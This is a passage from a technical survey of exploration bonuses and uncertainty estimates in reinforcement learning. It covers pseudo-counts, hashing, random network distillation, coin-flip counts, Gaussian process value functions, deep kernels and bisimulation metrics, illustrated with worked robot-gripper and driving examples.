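In a test on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the true number of visits, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them was also different. They could be used to rank the two situations by how often each had been visited, but a pseudo-count of 100 would not have corresponded to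 100 actual visits.

The pseudo-count's scale depends on how quickly the model learns. If a model moves its probabilities a fixed fraction α towards each new observation, its pseudo-count is ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.001, a state that makes up 2% of all observations has a pseudo-count of about 20, whether it has occurred 20 times or 20,000 times, so its bonus never fades. The theory therefore requires the learning rate to decay over time, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes. That paper replaces CTS with PixelCNN, a neural density model for images. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists further restrictions: the model must output normalised probabilities, must never lower a state's probability after seeing it, and must update exactly once per visit, which rules out ordinary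 training in batches.

The main test for these methods has been *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Bellemare and colleagues gave each screen a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 when N̂ is 0 and about 0.05 when N̂ is 1. Within 50 million frames their agent learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run later scored 6,600 points, whereas most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

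### Counting hash codes

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, avoid the density model by sorting states into buckets and counting the buckets. Their main method, SimHash, works as follows:

1. Turn the state into a vector g(s), which can simply be its pixels.
2. Draw k random directions once, at the start, and keep them.
3. Record for each direction whether g(s) points towards it or away from it. The k signs form the state's hash code.
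4. Add one to the table entry for that code, and pay the bonus c/√n(code).

Here two states are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. A vector's length doesn't matter, so doubling the brightness of every pixel leaves the code unchanged. Two vectors at an angle θ agree on each sign with probability 1 − θ/π. At 18 degrees this is 0.9, so the two states share a 16-sign code with probability 0.19 and a 64-sign code with probability 0.001. A short code groups different situations together, while a long one gives nearly every image its own code.

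Angles between raw images have little to do with what the images show. Tang and colleagues therefore also hash a learned code from the middle layer of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. They round each unit of that layer to 0 or 1. Rounding would erase a difference between two images that the autoencoder stored as 0.6 against 0.7, so they add noise to the units during training, which forces the network to use values further apart. The codes also have to stay stable as the autoencoder learns, because a state whose code changes loses its count. The matrix Λ of the elliptical score has the same problem when a network's features change.

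Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of hash with the same learning algorithm without a bonus. These are the average scores after 50 million steps:

| What the method hashes | Freeway | Frostbite | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bonus) | 16.5 | 2,869 | 486 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Raw pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 468 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
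| Hand-designed screen summary | 28.4 | 3,150 | 604 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Learned code | 33.5 | 5,214 | 482 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

The last three rows use the same counting rule, but on *Solaris* the hand-designed summary scored far below the version without a bonus, raw pixels scored about the same as that version, and the learned code scored far above it. No hash did well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the published pseudo-count agent scored 3,439 points, though it used a different learning algorithm.

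### Imitating a random network

**Random network distillation** (RND) doesn't count anything. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a network f with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the squared error

b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

which should be small near visited states and larger elsewhere. In a test on handwritten digits, they trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in training rose.

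The random target avoids a problem with earlier methods, which rewarded an agent for failing to predict its next observation and so attracted it to anything random, such as a television showing static. The output of f is a deterministic function of the state, and f̂ can have an architecture capable of representing it. The remaining errors come from a lack of similar examples, which is the intended signal, and from imperfect optimisation.

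Two states are similar under RND if training f̂ on one also reduces its error on the other. Which states are similar depends on the architecture, input scaling and length of training, so it is hard to say in advance. It is also unclear how quickly the bonus should fall with repeated visits.

A linear version shows roughly how fast the RND bonus shrinks. Suppose f and f̂ are both linear in fixed features, and ridge regression fits f̂. The target has no noise, so the only error is the bias from shrinking the weights, λφᵀΛ⁻¹w. The bonus is the square of this error, which averages λ²φᵀΛ⁻²φ over random weights w with variance 1. In the earlier example with λ = 1, 99 grips by the handle and none by the rim, the RND bonus is 1/10,000 for the handle and 1 for the rim. The elliptical score for the handle is 0.1. A bonus of order 1/n² falls within the range of Kolter and Ng's negative result, so linear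 RND cannot guarantee enough exploration. Real networks need not follow this rate, but Lobel and colleagues observed that the RND bonus fell faster than 1/√n for frequently visited states.

RND nevertheless performed well in Burda and colleagues' experiments. After nearly two billion frames of training, it averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400. It kept moving back and forth across a doorway, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and the agent could never predict which room it would be in. On *Venture*, RND scored 1,859 and the version without a bonus scored 0. On *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, the bonus made little difference.

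The RND agent also kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. Using the novelty score as a bonus draws the agent towards these states, but using it as a penalty would keep a robot away from them.

### Flipping a coin at every visit

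Lobel and colleagues recover a count using ordinary regression, without a density model. Suppose a robot flips a coin each time it visits a state, writes down +1 or −1, and averages the results. After one visit, the square of the average is always 1. After three visits, the squared average is 1 if all three flips agree, which happens with probability 1/4, and 1/9 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, and after n visits it is 1/n.

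The robot doesn't have to recognise the state to take this average. Each time it sees a state, it stores the image with d new coin flips as its label, and a network f learns to predict labels from images by minimising squared error. The same image has different labels on different visits, so the best prediction is their mean. The bonus is then

b(s) = √(‖f(s)‖²/d) ≈ 1/√n(s).

Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins. With that many, even if the network is perfect, the estimate of 1/n for a frequently visited state has a standard deviation of about 32%, and the bonus has a standard deviation of roughly 16%.

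As in RND, the way the network generalises determines which states count as similar. Lobel and colleagues show that if f is linear in the state vector s, the expected value of f(s)² is s(SᵀS)⁻¹sᵀ, where the rows of S are the states seen so far. This is the square of the elliptical score with λ = 0, so a coin-flip network can learn an elliptical score without inverting a matrix. Its labels are attached to stored images rather than feature vectors, so further training keeps the score consistent when the features change.

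For a state far from all the data, an untrained output tends to be near zero, which the formula would convert to a huge visit count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. This scaling holds only on average over the data, so a particular new state can still get a smaller bonus. The method also needs to keep old images, because a common state will later look new if it drops out of storage. For *Montezuma's Revenge* they stored 20 million entries and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for the other methods.

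In one experiment, bonuses were compared with true visit counts in a game on a 42 × 42 grid that the agent sees only as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to 1/√n, where n is the true count. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, while RND followed the right trend with much more scatter. This comparison tests the bonuses more directly than a game score, which also depends on the learning algorithm. But the grid has at most 1,764 positions, so the same images came back many times. The experiment therefore shows that the coin-flip network can recover counts when states repeat, but not how well it generalises when every image is new.

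Coin-flip bonuses beat RND on six of nine tasks with a simulated robot arm and tied on one. The two methods did about equally well on the standard *Montezuma's Revenge*, but coin-flip bonuses did better when Lobel and colleagues made the game more random. Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) counts prompt-response pairs, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) counts internal representations during reasoning.

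### Do the gains extend beyond a few games?

By 2019 several groups had reported record scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) combined the bonuses with the same algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. They tuned the settings on *Montezuma's Revenge* and kept them for the other games. They also tested ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best but occasionally takes a random one.

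The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best-known early version, pseudo-counts with CTS, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer methods. However, bonus methods did no better than ε-greedy on five of six games known for difficult exploration, and ε-greedy scored much higher on *Gravitar*. On easier games, the pseudo-count bonus lowered the score everywhere except *Seaquest*, while RND only matched ε-greedy. A bonus changes what the agent maximises, which is mostly a distraction where random actions already find the rewards.

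*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga et al., 2020), the full version of the study, concludes that architecture changes may explain recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* better than improved exploration does. This is a fair criticism of the published comparisons, but it doesn't show that the bonuses are useless. Taïga and colleagues left out techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important for RND, and trained for about a tenth as long. Settings tuned on one game may also work poorly on others. Later, *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reported above-human scores on all eight hard games in its test with RECODE, a bonus that counts clusters of learned features. Those games did not repeat actions at random, so they were easier than the ones Taïga and colleagues used.

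### From bonus to penalty

An offline learner can subtract the same scores to stay close to its data, but the scores must also depend on the action, and most of the bonuses above depend only on the state. Offline training uses only logged states, so a score that ignores the action would penalize a logged grip and one absent from the data equally. Tang and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs for exploration and found no significant benefit, possibly because their policies were random enough to try most actions anyway, but an offline learner can't rely on that randomness.

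RND can take a state and an action together as easily as a state alone. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) found that RND's error didn't separate logged actions from unfamiliar ones well enough to serve as a penalty. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) revisited this result and argued that RND can tell the actions apart, but the policy network cannot find the actions with a low penalty when the random network combines state and action naively.

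A score can separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well and still work badly as a penalty. Suppose the operator always kept the gripper nearly still in some state, and the penalty is 0 for movements of up to 1 cm and 1 for anything larger. This penalty separates the two kinds of action perfectly. But a policy network learns by following the slope of the penalty, and the slope at 5 cm is zero, so training doesn't move the policy back toward the data. A smooth penalty that rises with distance would, even if it classified borderline actions less well. So measuring how well a score separates actions doesn't show whether it will work as a penalty, and a poor final policy doesn't prove that the score separates them badly.

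Nikulin and colleagues changed the conditioning to feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which uses one input to scale and shift each feature computed from the other. An ordinary layer given state and action side by side only adds their contributions before its nonlinearity. Scaling lets the state change how strongly the output responds to each aspect of the action. They combined this version of RND with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and tested it on D4RL, a collection of logged datasets for simulated control tasks. They report returns comparable to those of ensemble-based methods and well above those of other ensemble-free methods.

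This result is good evidence against the claim that RND is inherently unsuitable as a penalty. It is weaker evidence that the RND error measures how wrong a value estimate is, because a penalty can produce a good policy just by keeping the policy near the logged actions, whether or not the penalty's size matches the error of Q at each of those actions. A policy that minimises the RND error may also select unfamiliar actions where that error is wrongly low.

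Counts can also limit how much a policy relies on a learned dynamics model. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, Kim and Oh (2023) estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset and use these counts to quantify the model's error. Their method, Count-MORL, makes the model more conservative where counts are low, so the policy gains less from predicted outcomes that few observations support. They prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal under their assumptions, and report that a version using hash codes significantly outperforms existing offline algorithms on the D4RL benchmark.

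Hashing suits a fixed dataset well because the learner can fill the table once, and the codes never change if the hash stays fixed. Pairs that occur only in imagined rollouts are harder to handle because their codes may have a count of zero, which makes c/√n infinite. The learner therefore needs a finite alternative such as c/√(n + 1), which gives all empty buckets the same penalty, however far they are from the data. A neural score can still differ between them, though nothing ensures that it does so correctly.

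### What a count misses

A visit count depends on which observations the method treats as the same state, and that grouping may have little to do with the task. If someone puts a patterned cloth on the table, a hash of the pixels may have a count of zero, even though the robot can grip the mug as before. An exploring robot would waste time on the cloth, and an offline robot would avoid a grip that works. Tang and colleagues conclude that a good hash must have the right granularity and encode information relevant to solving the task. Learned state metrics serve the same aim by basing distance on rewards and transitions.

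The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the hash doesn't register what is inside a mug, a full one has the same code as thousands of empty ones. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give a definition of epistemic uncertainty that exposes the problem. They define it as excess risk, the expected error of a prediction beyond what randomness makes unavoidable. For a prediction f(x) of an outcome with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the expected squared error is

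σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²,

and the excess is the second term. For the full mug in the earlier example, with a predicted reward of 0.80 and a true one of 0, the excess is 0.64. More grips of empty mugs lower the count bonus but not this excess. The excess comes from a model that can't represent the difference between the mugs, and a count only measures how much data the model has.

Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's error, then subtract an estimate of the randomness. One of the second model's inputs can be a measure of data density, so a count can still contribute to the uncertainty estimate without being the whole of it. However, the second model needs examples of the errors it should predict, and the robot's logs contain none for full mugs until it has spilled at least one. Even then, an error predictor whose only input is the hash code would average that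 spill with all the successful grips. It would need the camera image, or some other input that distinguishes a full mug from an empty one.

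## What do Gaussian processes add to value functions, and what is lost when the kernel is a deep network?

A Gaussian process can produce a value estimate and its uncertainty together, whereas counts and error predictors attach a score to an estimate from another method. A robot observes only the rewards that follow a state, never the state's value, so ordinary regression has no targets to fit. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003) solved this problem in *Bayes Meets Bellman* with **Gaussian process temporal-difference learning** (GPTD), which treats each reward as a noisy measurement of the difference between two values.

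### Rewards as differences between values

If a policy moves the robot from state sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ with reward rᵢ, then

rᵢ = V(sᵢ) − γV(sᵢ₊₁) + Nᵢ,

where Nᵢ is noise. Stacking these equations for a whole trajectory gives r = HV + N. Each row of the matrix H contains a 1 for the current state, a −γ for the next one, and zeros elsewhere. The prior on V is a Gaussian process with mean 0 and kernel k. Since the rewards are linear in V and the noise is Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian, with

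mean(s) = k(s)ᵀ Hᵀ (HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ r and

variance(s) = k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀ Hᵀ (HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ H k(s).

Here k(s) is the vector of kernel values between s and the visited states, K is the matrix of kernel values among the visited states, and Σ is the noise covariance. The formula is the usual Gaussian process variance with H inserted, because the data are differences of values.

In an example episode, a gripper hovers above a mug (state A), holds it (state B), then puts it in the rack. The rewards are 0 and 1, and γ = 1. The prior variance is 1, A and B have no prior correlation, and each reward has independent noise of variance 1. The posterior means are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, with variances of 0.6 and 0.4. A is more uncertain because there are two noisy rewards between it and the end of the episode, and only one between B and the end. In a third state, C, which the robot has never visited, it holds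 the mug slightly further left. If the kernel value between C and B is 0.8, C has a mean of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a variance of 0.62.

The variance can also stay high in a state that the robot has visited often. Suppose the logs contain a thousand transitions from A to B, but every recording stops at B. These data determine V(A) − V(B) almost exactly but give no other information about either value. The variance of V(A) stays at about 0.5, half its prior value, however many such transitions are added, whereas a count bonus of 1/√n would have fallen to 0.03. The main thing a Gaussian process adds here is uncertainty about the return, which remains even in a familiar state if the consequences are unknown.

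### When the next state is random

The 2003 model assumes that the noise in one reward is independent of the noise in the next. This is correct if only the rewards are random, but not if the transitions are random too. Suppose that from A the arm ends up with a firm or loose grip, with equal probability. A firm grip always earns 1 and a loose one always earns 0, so V(A) is 0.5. The step from A to a firm grip has a reward of 0, although the value rises from 0.5 to 1. The model has no term for this gap except reward noise, so the fit moves the two values closer together to reduce that noise. With unlimited data, the estimates converge to 0.75 for the firm grip and 0.25 for the loose one, instead of the correct 1 and 0, even though their variance goes to zero.

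Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, corrected this by working out where the noise comes from. The return from a state is its value plus a chance deviation ΔV(s). Substituting this into the equation for the return gives

Nᵢ = ΔV(sᵢ) − γΔV(sᵢ₊₁).

The deviation at sᵢ₊₁ also appears in the next equation, with the opposite sign, so neighbouring noise terms are negatively correlated. If all the deviations are independent with variance σ², the noise covariance changes from Σ = σ²I to Σ = σ²HHᵀ. For complete episodes, the new model is equivalent to ordinary Gaussian process regression on the observed returns. The firm and loose grips now converge to 1 and 0. In the first example, the observed return is 1 from both A and B, so both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5.

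Engel and colleagues compared the two versions on a random walk along a line of ten states. When every step moved to the right, both versions reached the same low error. When some steps moved to the left, only the original version settled on wrong values.

The new model still assumes that the deviations are independent, which Engel and colleagues admit is clearly wrong in most realistic problems. They point out that estimates from returns are consistent anyway, meaning they approach the true values as data accumulate. That argument supports the mean but not the variance. Suppose an episode has 50 steps through nearly identical states, and one chance event at the end decides whether the return is 1 or 0. All 50 returns depend on the same event, but the model treats them as 50 independent observations. If the prior variance and σ² are both 1, the resulting variance is about 0.02, whereas counting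 the episode as one observation would give 0.5.

### Choosing actions, and keeping the matrix small

To choose actions without a dynamics model, the robot needs Q, the value of each state-action pair. Engel and colleagues estimate Q with the same equations, using the product of a kernel over states and a kernel over actions. They call this method GPSARSA, after SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the value of the policy it is currently following.

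Exact inference again takes cubic work, now in the number of time steps t. To reduce it, Engel and colleagues keep a dictionary of m representative points. A new point x enters the dictionary only if

k(x,x) − k̃(x)ᵀ K̃⁻¹ k̃(x) > ν,

where K̃ and k̃ contain kernel values for the dictionary points and ν is a threshold. The left side is the variance of a noise-free Gaussian process at x, so the algorithm already uses a distance-aware score to decide which experiences are new enough to store. In a simulated two-dimensional maze, 200 episodes required only 150 to 160 stored pairs.

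*Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation* (Gašić and Young, 2014) reports the most thorough practical test. The system helped callers find one of about 150 restaurants in Cambridge by telephone. Because speech recognition is unreliable, the state was a probability distribution over what the caller might want, summarised in 129 features. The policy chose among 16 kinds of response, such as asking the caller to confirm an area. A successful dialogue earned 20 points, minus one for every turn.

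They compared GP-SARSA (their spelling) with natural actor-critic, a gradient method. After training, they tested each policy in about 400 calls with paid volunteers:

| Method | Training dialogues | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural actor-critic | 10,000 simulated | 87.3% | 8.9 |
| Natural actor-critic | 100,000 simulated | 91.8% | 11.9 |
| GP-SARSA | 10,000 simulated | 93.5% | 12.5 |
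| GP-SARSA | 100,000 simulated | 91.2% | 11.6 |
| GP-SARSA | about 1,000 with people | 96.8% | 13.4 |

The Gaussian process clearly needed less data. The result in the last row also reflects the change from simulated callers to real ones, so it isn't due to the algorithm alone. The policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues, or about 60,000 time steps at around six turns per dialogue, used a dictionary of 1,569 points. With t time steps and m dictionary points, inference takes on the order of tm² operations instead of t³, which is about 1,500 times fewer here.

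The variance's contribution is less clear. GP-SARSA explored by drawing a value for each possible response from its posterior and choosing the response with the highest draw. This performed much better during training than a version of GP-SARSA that explored at random, but only slightly better in tests after training. Most of the reduction in the data needed therefore probably comes from the kernel, which lets each dialogue inform the values of similar ones.

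The variance also had the wrong scale. With the posterior as computed, the policy learned quickly but settled on an inferior solution, so Gašić and Young multiplied the standard deviation by 3 to get enough exploration. They give two reasons for the problem: the variance depends only on which inputs the system has seen, not on the outcomes, and this kind of sparse approximation can be overconfident. The factor of 3 gave the best results for exploration in this system, but it doesn't determine how large a penalty should be or where to set the threshold of a gate.

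*Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* (2021) replaces the growing dictionary with a fixed number of random features, which makes online updates scalable. Its worst-case bounds compare its prediction errors with those of a fixed value function, and they hold even if the modelling assumptions are false. But they bound only prediction error, so they do not show that the variance is accurate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' objection to using finitely many features also applies.

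### When the target is itself an estimate

GP-SARSA evaluates the policy that is collecting the data, but an offline learner has to find a better policy than the one that generated its logs, which requires an off-policy method. *Off-policy reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (Chowdhary, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents GPQ, an off-policy method that fits a Gaussian process to the Q-learning target r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

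GPQ cannot use GPTD's exact calculation because the maximum is not a linear function of Q. It instead inserts its current estimate for the next state and treats the result as an observation, so its variance leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate. In the earlier example, a thousand recordings stop at B. If the true value of both A and B is 1 but the estimate for B is still at its prior mean of 0, every target for A is also 0. GPQ's regression treats each of these targets as independent evidence, although they all repeat the same estimate. After 99 such targets with noise variance 1, the estimate for A is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true value is ten standard deviations away. GPTD would have kept V(B) as an unknown and left V(A) uncertain.

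The error is also slow to disappear. If the robot later learns the correct value of B, new targets for A will be 1, but the regression averages them with the old ones. Raising the estimate for A to 0.9 takes 900 correct targets. Recomputing all the stored targets, as in batch training, removes this delay, but the variance is the same before and after the correction.

Recomputing the targets creates a different problem, because the estimates may never converge. The mean of a Gaussian process at any point is a weighted sum of the targets. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1/γ everywhere, each round of recomputation brings successive sets of targets closer together, and the estimates converge. Assuming more noise makes the weights smaller, so enough assumed noise guarantees convergence. Chowdhary and colleagues establish sufficient conditions of this general type on the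 Gaussian process's settings in the batch case. But a noise level chosen to ensure convergence no longer describes how random the returns are, and the posterior variance depends directly on that noise level.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) proves that earlier model-free methods that learn online with Gaussian processes can take an exponential number of steps to find an optimal policy. It proposes delayed GPQ (DGPQ), which has a guarantee of sample efficiency, and demonstrates it in real time on a five-dimensional aircraft simulator. According to the reading notes *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes (JAS 2014)* (2022), DGPQ stores a value function separately from the Gaussian process and overwrites part of that function only when enough data contradict it. It then resets the Gaussian process's confidence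 bounds so that old targets no longer impede learning from new ones.

This fix makes sense for learning, but it makes the variance even less suitable as a measure of familiarity. Immediately after a reset, a state that the robot has visited ten thousand times can have the same variance as one it has never seen. A designer who wants to use DGPQ with a gate would need a second score that does not reset.

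### Learning the kernel

All these methods need someone to specify which situations are similar. Gašić and Young also tried kernels that compare the full probability distributions over callers' wishes, which would have made the 129 hand-designed features unnecessary. The policies did learn, but they performed worse than the ones with the designed features. For camera images the problem is harder still, and the natural step is to learn the features with a network h and apply the kernel to them:

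k_deep(s,s′) = k(h(s), h(s′)).

This is a **deep kernel**. The GPTD equations still hold if h is fixed, so a deep kernel value function can keep V(A) uncertain when the recordings stop at B. The simplest version uses a linear kernel. It is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on the last layer's features and gives the elliptical score.

Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, studies this last-layer version on regression problems and finds that ordinary training can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, particularly in gaps between groups of data. A small example shows how. Suppose the logs contain n mugs at the left end of the table, x = −1, and n at the right end, x = 1, and the network has learned the features (1, x). The variance at position x is then proportional to

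(1 + x²)/(2n + λ).

In the middle of the table, where the logs contain no mugs, the head's predicted variance is half as large as at the ends. This is correct for a straight line, since two well-measured ends determine the middle. But the network learned its features from data at the ends, and features that bend in the middle would have fitted that data equally well. The variance leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated with the features held fixed.

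Lorsung's remedy, LUNA, adds extra output layers during training and encourages them to fit the data but extrapolate differently from one another. This forces the shared features to support several possible functions in the gap. After training, Lorsung discards the extra layers and fits one Bayesian output layer to the features.

Another way to train a deep kernel is to choose the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets y under the Gaussian process prior. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

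−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C|, where C = K + σ²I.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility, since the determinant |C| is large when the kernel lets many points vary independently. This penalty usually protects against overfitting when the kernel has only two or three adjustable parameters. A deep kernel may have millions, and the network can reduce the penalty by moving training points together in feature space.

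For two images that each have a target of 1, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the expression above equals −1.00 if their features are far apart and 0.30 if their features coincide. The data are therefore 3.7 times as probable when the features coincide. This is true whatever the images show, so here the objective itself encourages feature collapse by rewarding the network for merging any two inputs with the same target.

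A deep kernel overfits when some of the targets differ by chance. Suppose a wet mug sometimes slips, and the shadows in the images happen to differ between the successes and the failures. A flexible network can use the shadows to map all the successes to one point in feature space and all the failures to another. Outcomes at each point are then consistent, so the Gaussian process predicts the result of the next grip from the shadow with a small variance. The features now encode variation that should have counted as noise. Bayesian averaging doesn't prevent this, because it averages over functions of given features, not over the features themselves.

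Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because values change with the policy. Early in training, the arm may fail with full and empty mugs alike, so both have a value near 0 and the objective favours merging their features. Once the policy improves, their values differ, but the features no longer distinguish them. Until training separates them again, data about empty mugs will lower the variance for full ones.

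### What spectral normalization can and cannot restore

Spectral normalization and residual connections limit how much a deep kernel's network can stretch or shrink distances. Because stretching is limited, two images that differ only in their shadows cannot end up far apart in feature space. The Gaussian process therefore still predicts similar values for them and treats a difference in their targets, such as one caused by a slip, as noise. The limit on shrinking also keeps very different images from merging when their targets agree. The variance then depends on the distance between inputs again, to the extent that the limits hold across the whole network.

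The kernel's length scale ℓ can undo this protection if training also chooses it. A very short ℓ separates the two shadows, and a very long one makes the two different images look alike, so the designer has to fix ℓ or restrict its range.

A smooth feature map also fits some value functions badly. Suppose a mug one centimetre inside the edge of a table is safe and has value 1, but one centimetre beyond the edge it falls and breaks, for a value of −1. With a prior variance of 1 and a length scale ℓ equivalent to 10 cm, the prior correlation between the values at these two positions is 0.98, so a difference of 2 is ten prior standard deviations. The model will smooth over the edge and report low uncertainty there, because it has data on both sides. Shortening ℓ would let the model fit the edge, but would raise the variance between data points everywhere else on the table.

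Spectral normalization does not correct errors in the targets. If all the targets contain the same wrong guess about the next state, the variance shrinks just as it does with a fixed kernel. Spectral normalization also does not keep the head's covariance matrix up to date when the features change.

There is very little direct evidence for spectrally normalized Gaussian process value functions. The image results from van Amersfoort and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues concern classifiers, whose labels stay the same throughout training. Lorsung includes Liu and colleagues' method in regression benchmarks, which are closer to value estimation but also have fixed targets. On one synthetic dataset with a gap, LUNA's features had a higher log-likelihood than the spectrally normalized model's features when transferred to new data. However, Lorsung argues that log-likelihood measures how well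 the uncertainty matches the variation in the data, not whether it detects a lack of data, so this comparison doesn't show which method would make the better novelty score.

The dialogue and maze experiments involve value functions, but the designers specified the kernels. *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena, 2025) comes closer to current deep reinforcement learning. It uses deep Gaussian processes, which stack Gaussian processes in layers, for both the policy and the value function, and reports returns competitive with those of proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm. This architecture differs from a Gaussian process head on a spectrally normalized network, and competitive returns don't show that the variance is high where the value estimate is wrong.

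## Which differences between states matter for the task?

Kernels, hash codes and feature densities all need a rule for which situations are alike, and a rule based on how images look can rate a harmless change as larger than a dangerous one. Suppose a self-driving car has logs from one stretch of road. In one new scene, a billboard has gone up and covers 10,000 pixels of the camera image. In another, a tyre lies in the lane 60 metres ahead and covers 100 pixels. If every affected pixel changes by the same amount, Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of affected pixels, so the billboard scene is ten times as far from the logs as the tyre scene. A gate that stops the car when the distance exceeds a threshold between these two values would stop it for the billboard but not for the tyre.

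Learned features can have the same fault. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) point out that an autoencoder has to encode clouds and buildings to reconstruct them, whether or not they affect driving. Zhang and colleagues want two images to have the same code whenever the relevant details agree, such as the direction of the road and the positions of other cars.

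### A distance defined by consequences

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. This is too strict for practical use, because probabilities estimated from data never match exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace it with a **bisimulation metric**, which they first presented in 2004:

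d(s,t) = max over a of { c_R |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + c_T W( P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a) ) }.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. W is the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions of next states. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states. Each move from u to v contributes the amount of probability moved times d(u,v), and W is the smallest possible total.

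The definition is circular because W depends on d. We can solve it by setting every distance to zero, then repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side using the latest distances. The distances never decrease, and after n rounds they are within c_Tⁿ of their final values, called the *fixed point*.

If c_T is at least γ, this distance limits how much the optimal values V\* of two states can differ:

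c_R |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s,t).

The proof follows the Bellman equation. Two states differ in value because their immediate rewards or their expected next values differ, and the Wasserstein term bounds the difference in expected next value.

For the car, take γ = 0.9, c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, and suppose for now that it can only keep driving. The clear road, the billboard scene and the tyre scene all give a reward of 1 in the current step. The first two lead to open road. The tyre scene leads to open road with probability 0.6 and to a crash with probability 0.4. From then on, the reward is 1 per step on open road and 0 after a crash, whatever the car does. The distances are

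- open road and crash: d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9d, so d = 1
- clear road and billboard: 0
- clear road and tyre: 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36.

The value of the clear road is 10 and that of the tyre scene is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 6.4. The difference of 3.6, times c_R, is 0.36, so the bound is exact here. The calculated distance between the two scenes is 0 after the first round, because the immediate rewards are equal, but rises to 0.036 after the second round and 0.358 after the fiftieth.

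The computation needs a list of all states, and its running time grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Ferns and colleagues demonstrate it on a grid of 25 cells, which has far fewer states than a task with camera images.

### The metric for one policy

Now let the car brake as well. Braking gives a reward of 0.9 for that step and always leads to open road. The optimal value of the tyre scene rises to 9.9, only 0.1 below that of the clear road. The distance stays at 0.36, however, because the maximum still compares what happens if the car keeps driving. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, criticises this pessimism and constructs states with equal optimal values whose distance can be arbitrarily large. His on-policy metric compares only what a given policy π does:

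d_π(s,t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γW( P_π(·|s), P_π(·|t) ),

where r_π and P_π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution under π. It satisfies |V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s,t). If the policy brakes for the tyre and drives on otherwise, the distance between the two scenes is 0.1. If it never brakes, the distance is 3.6.

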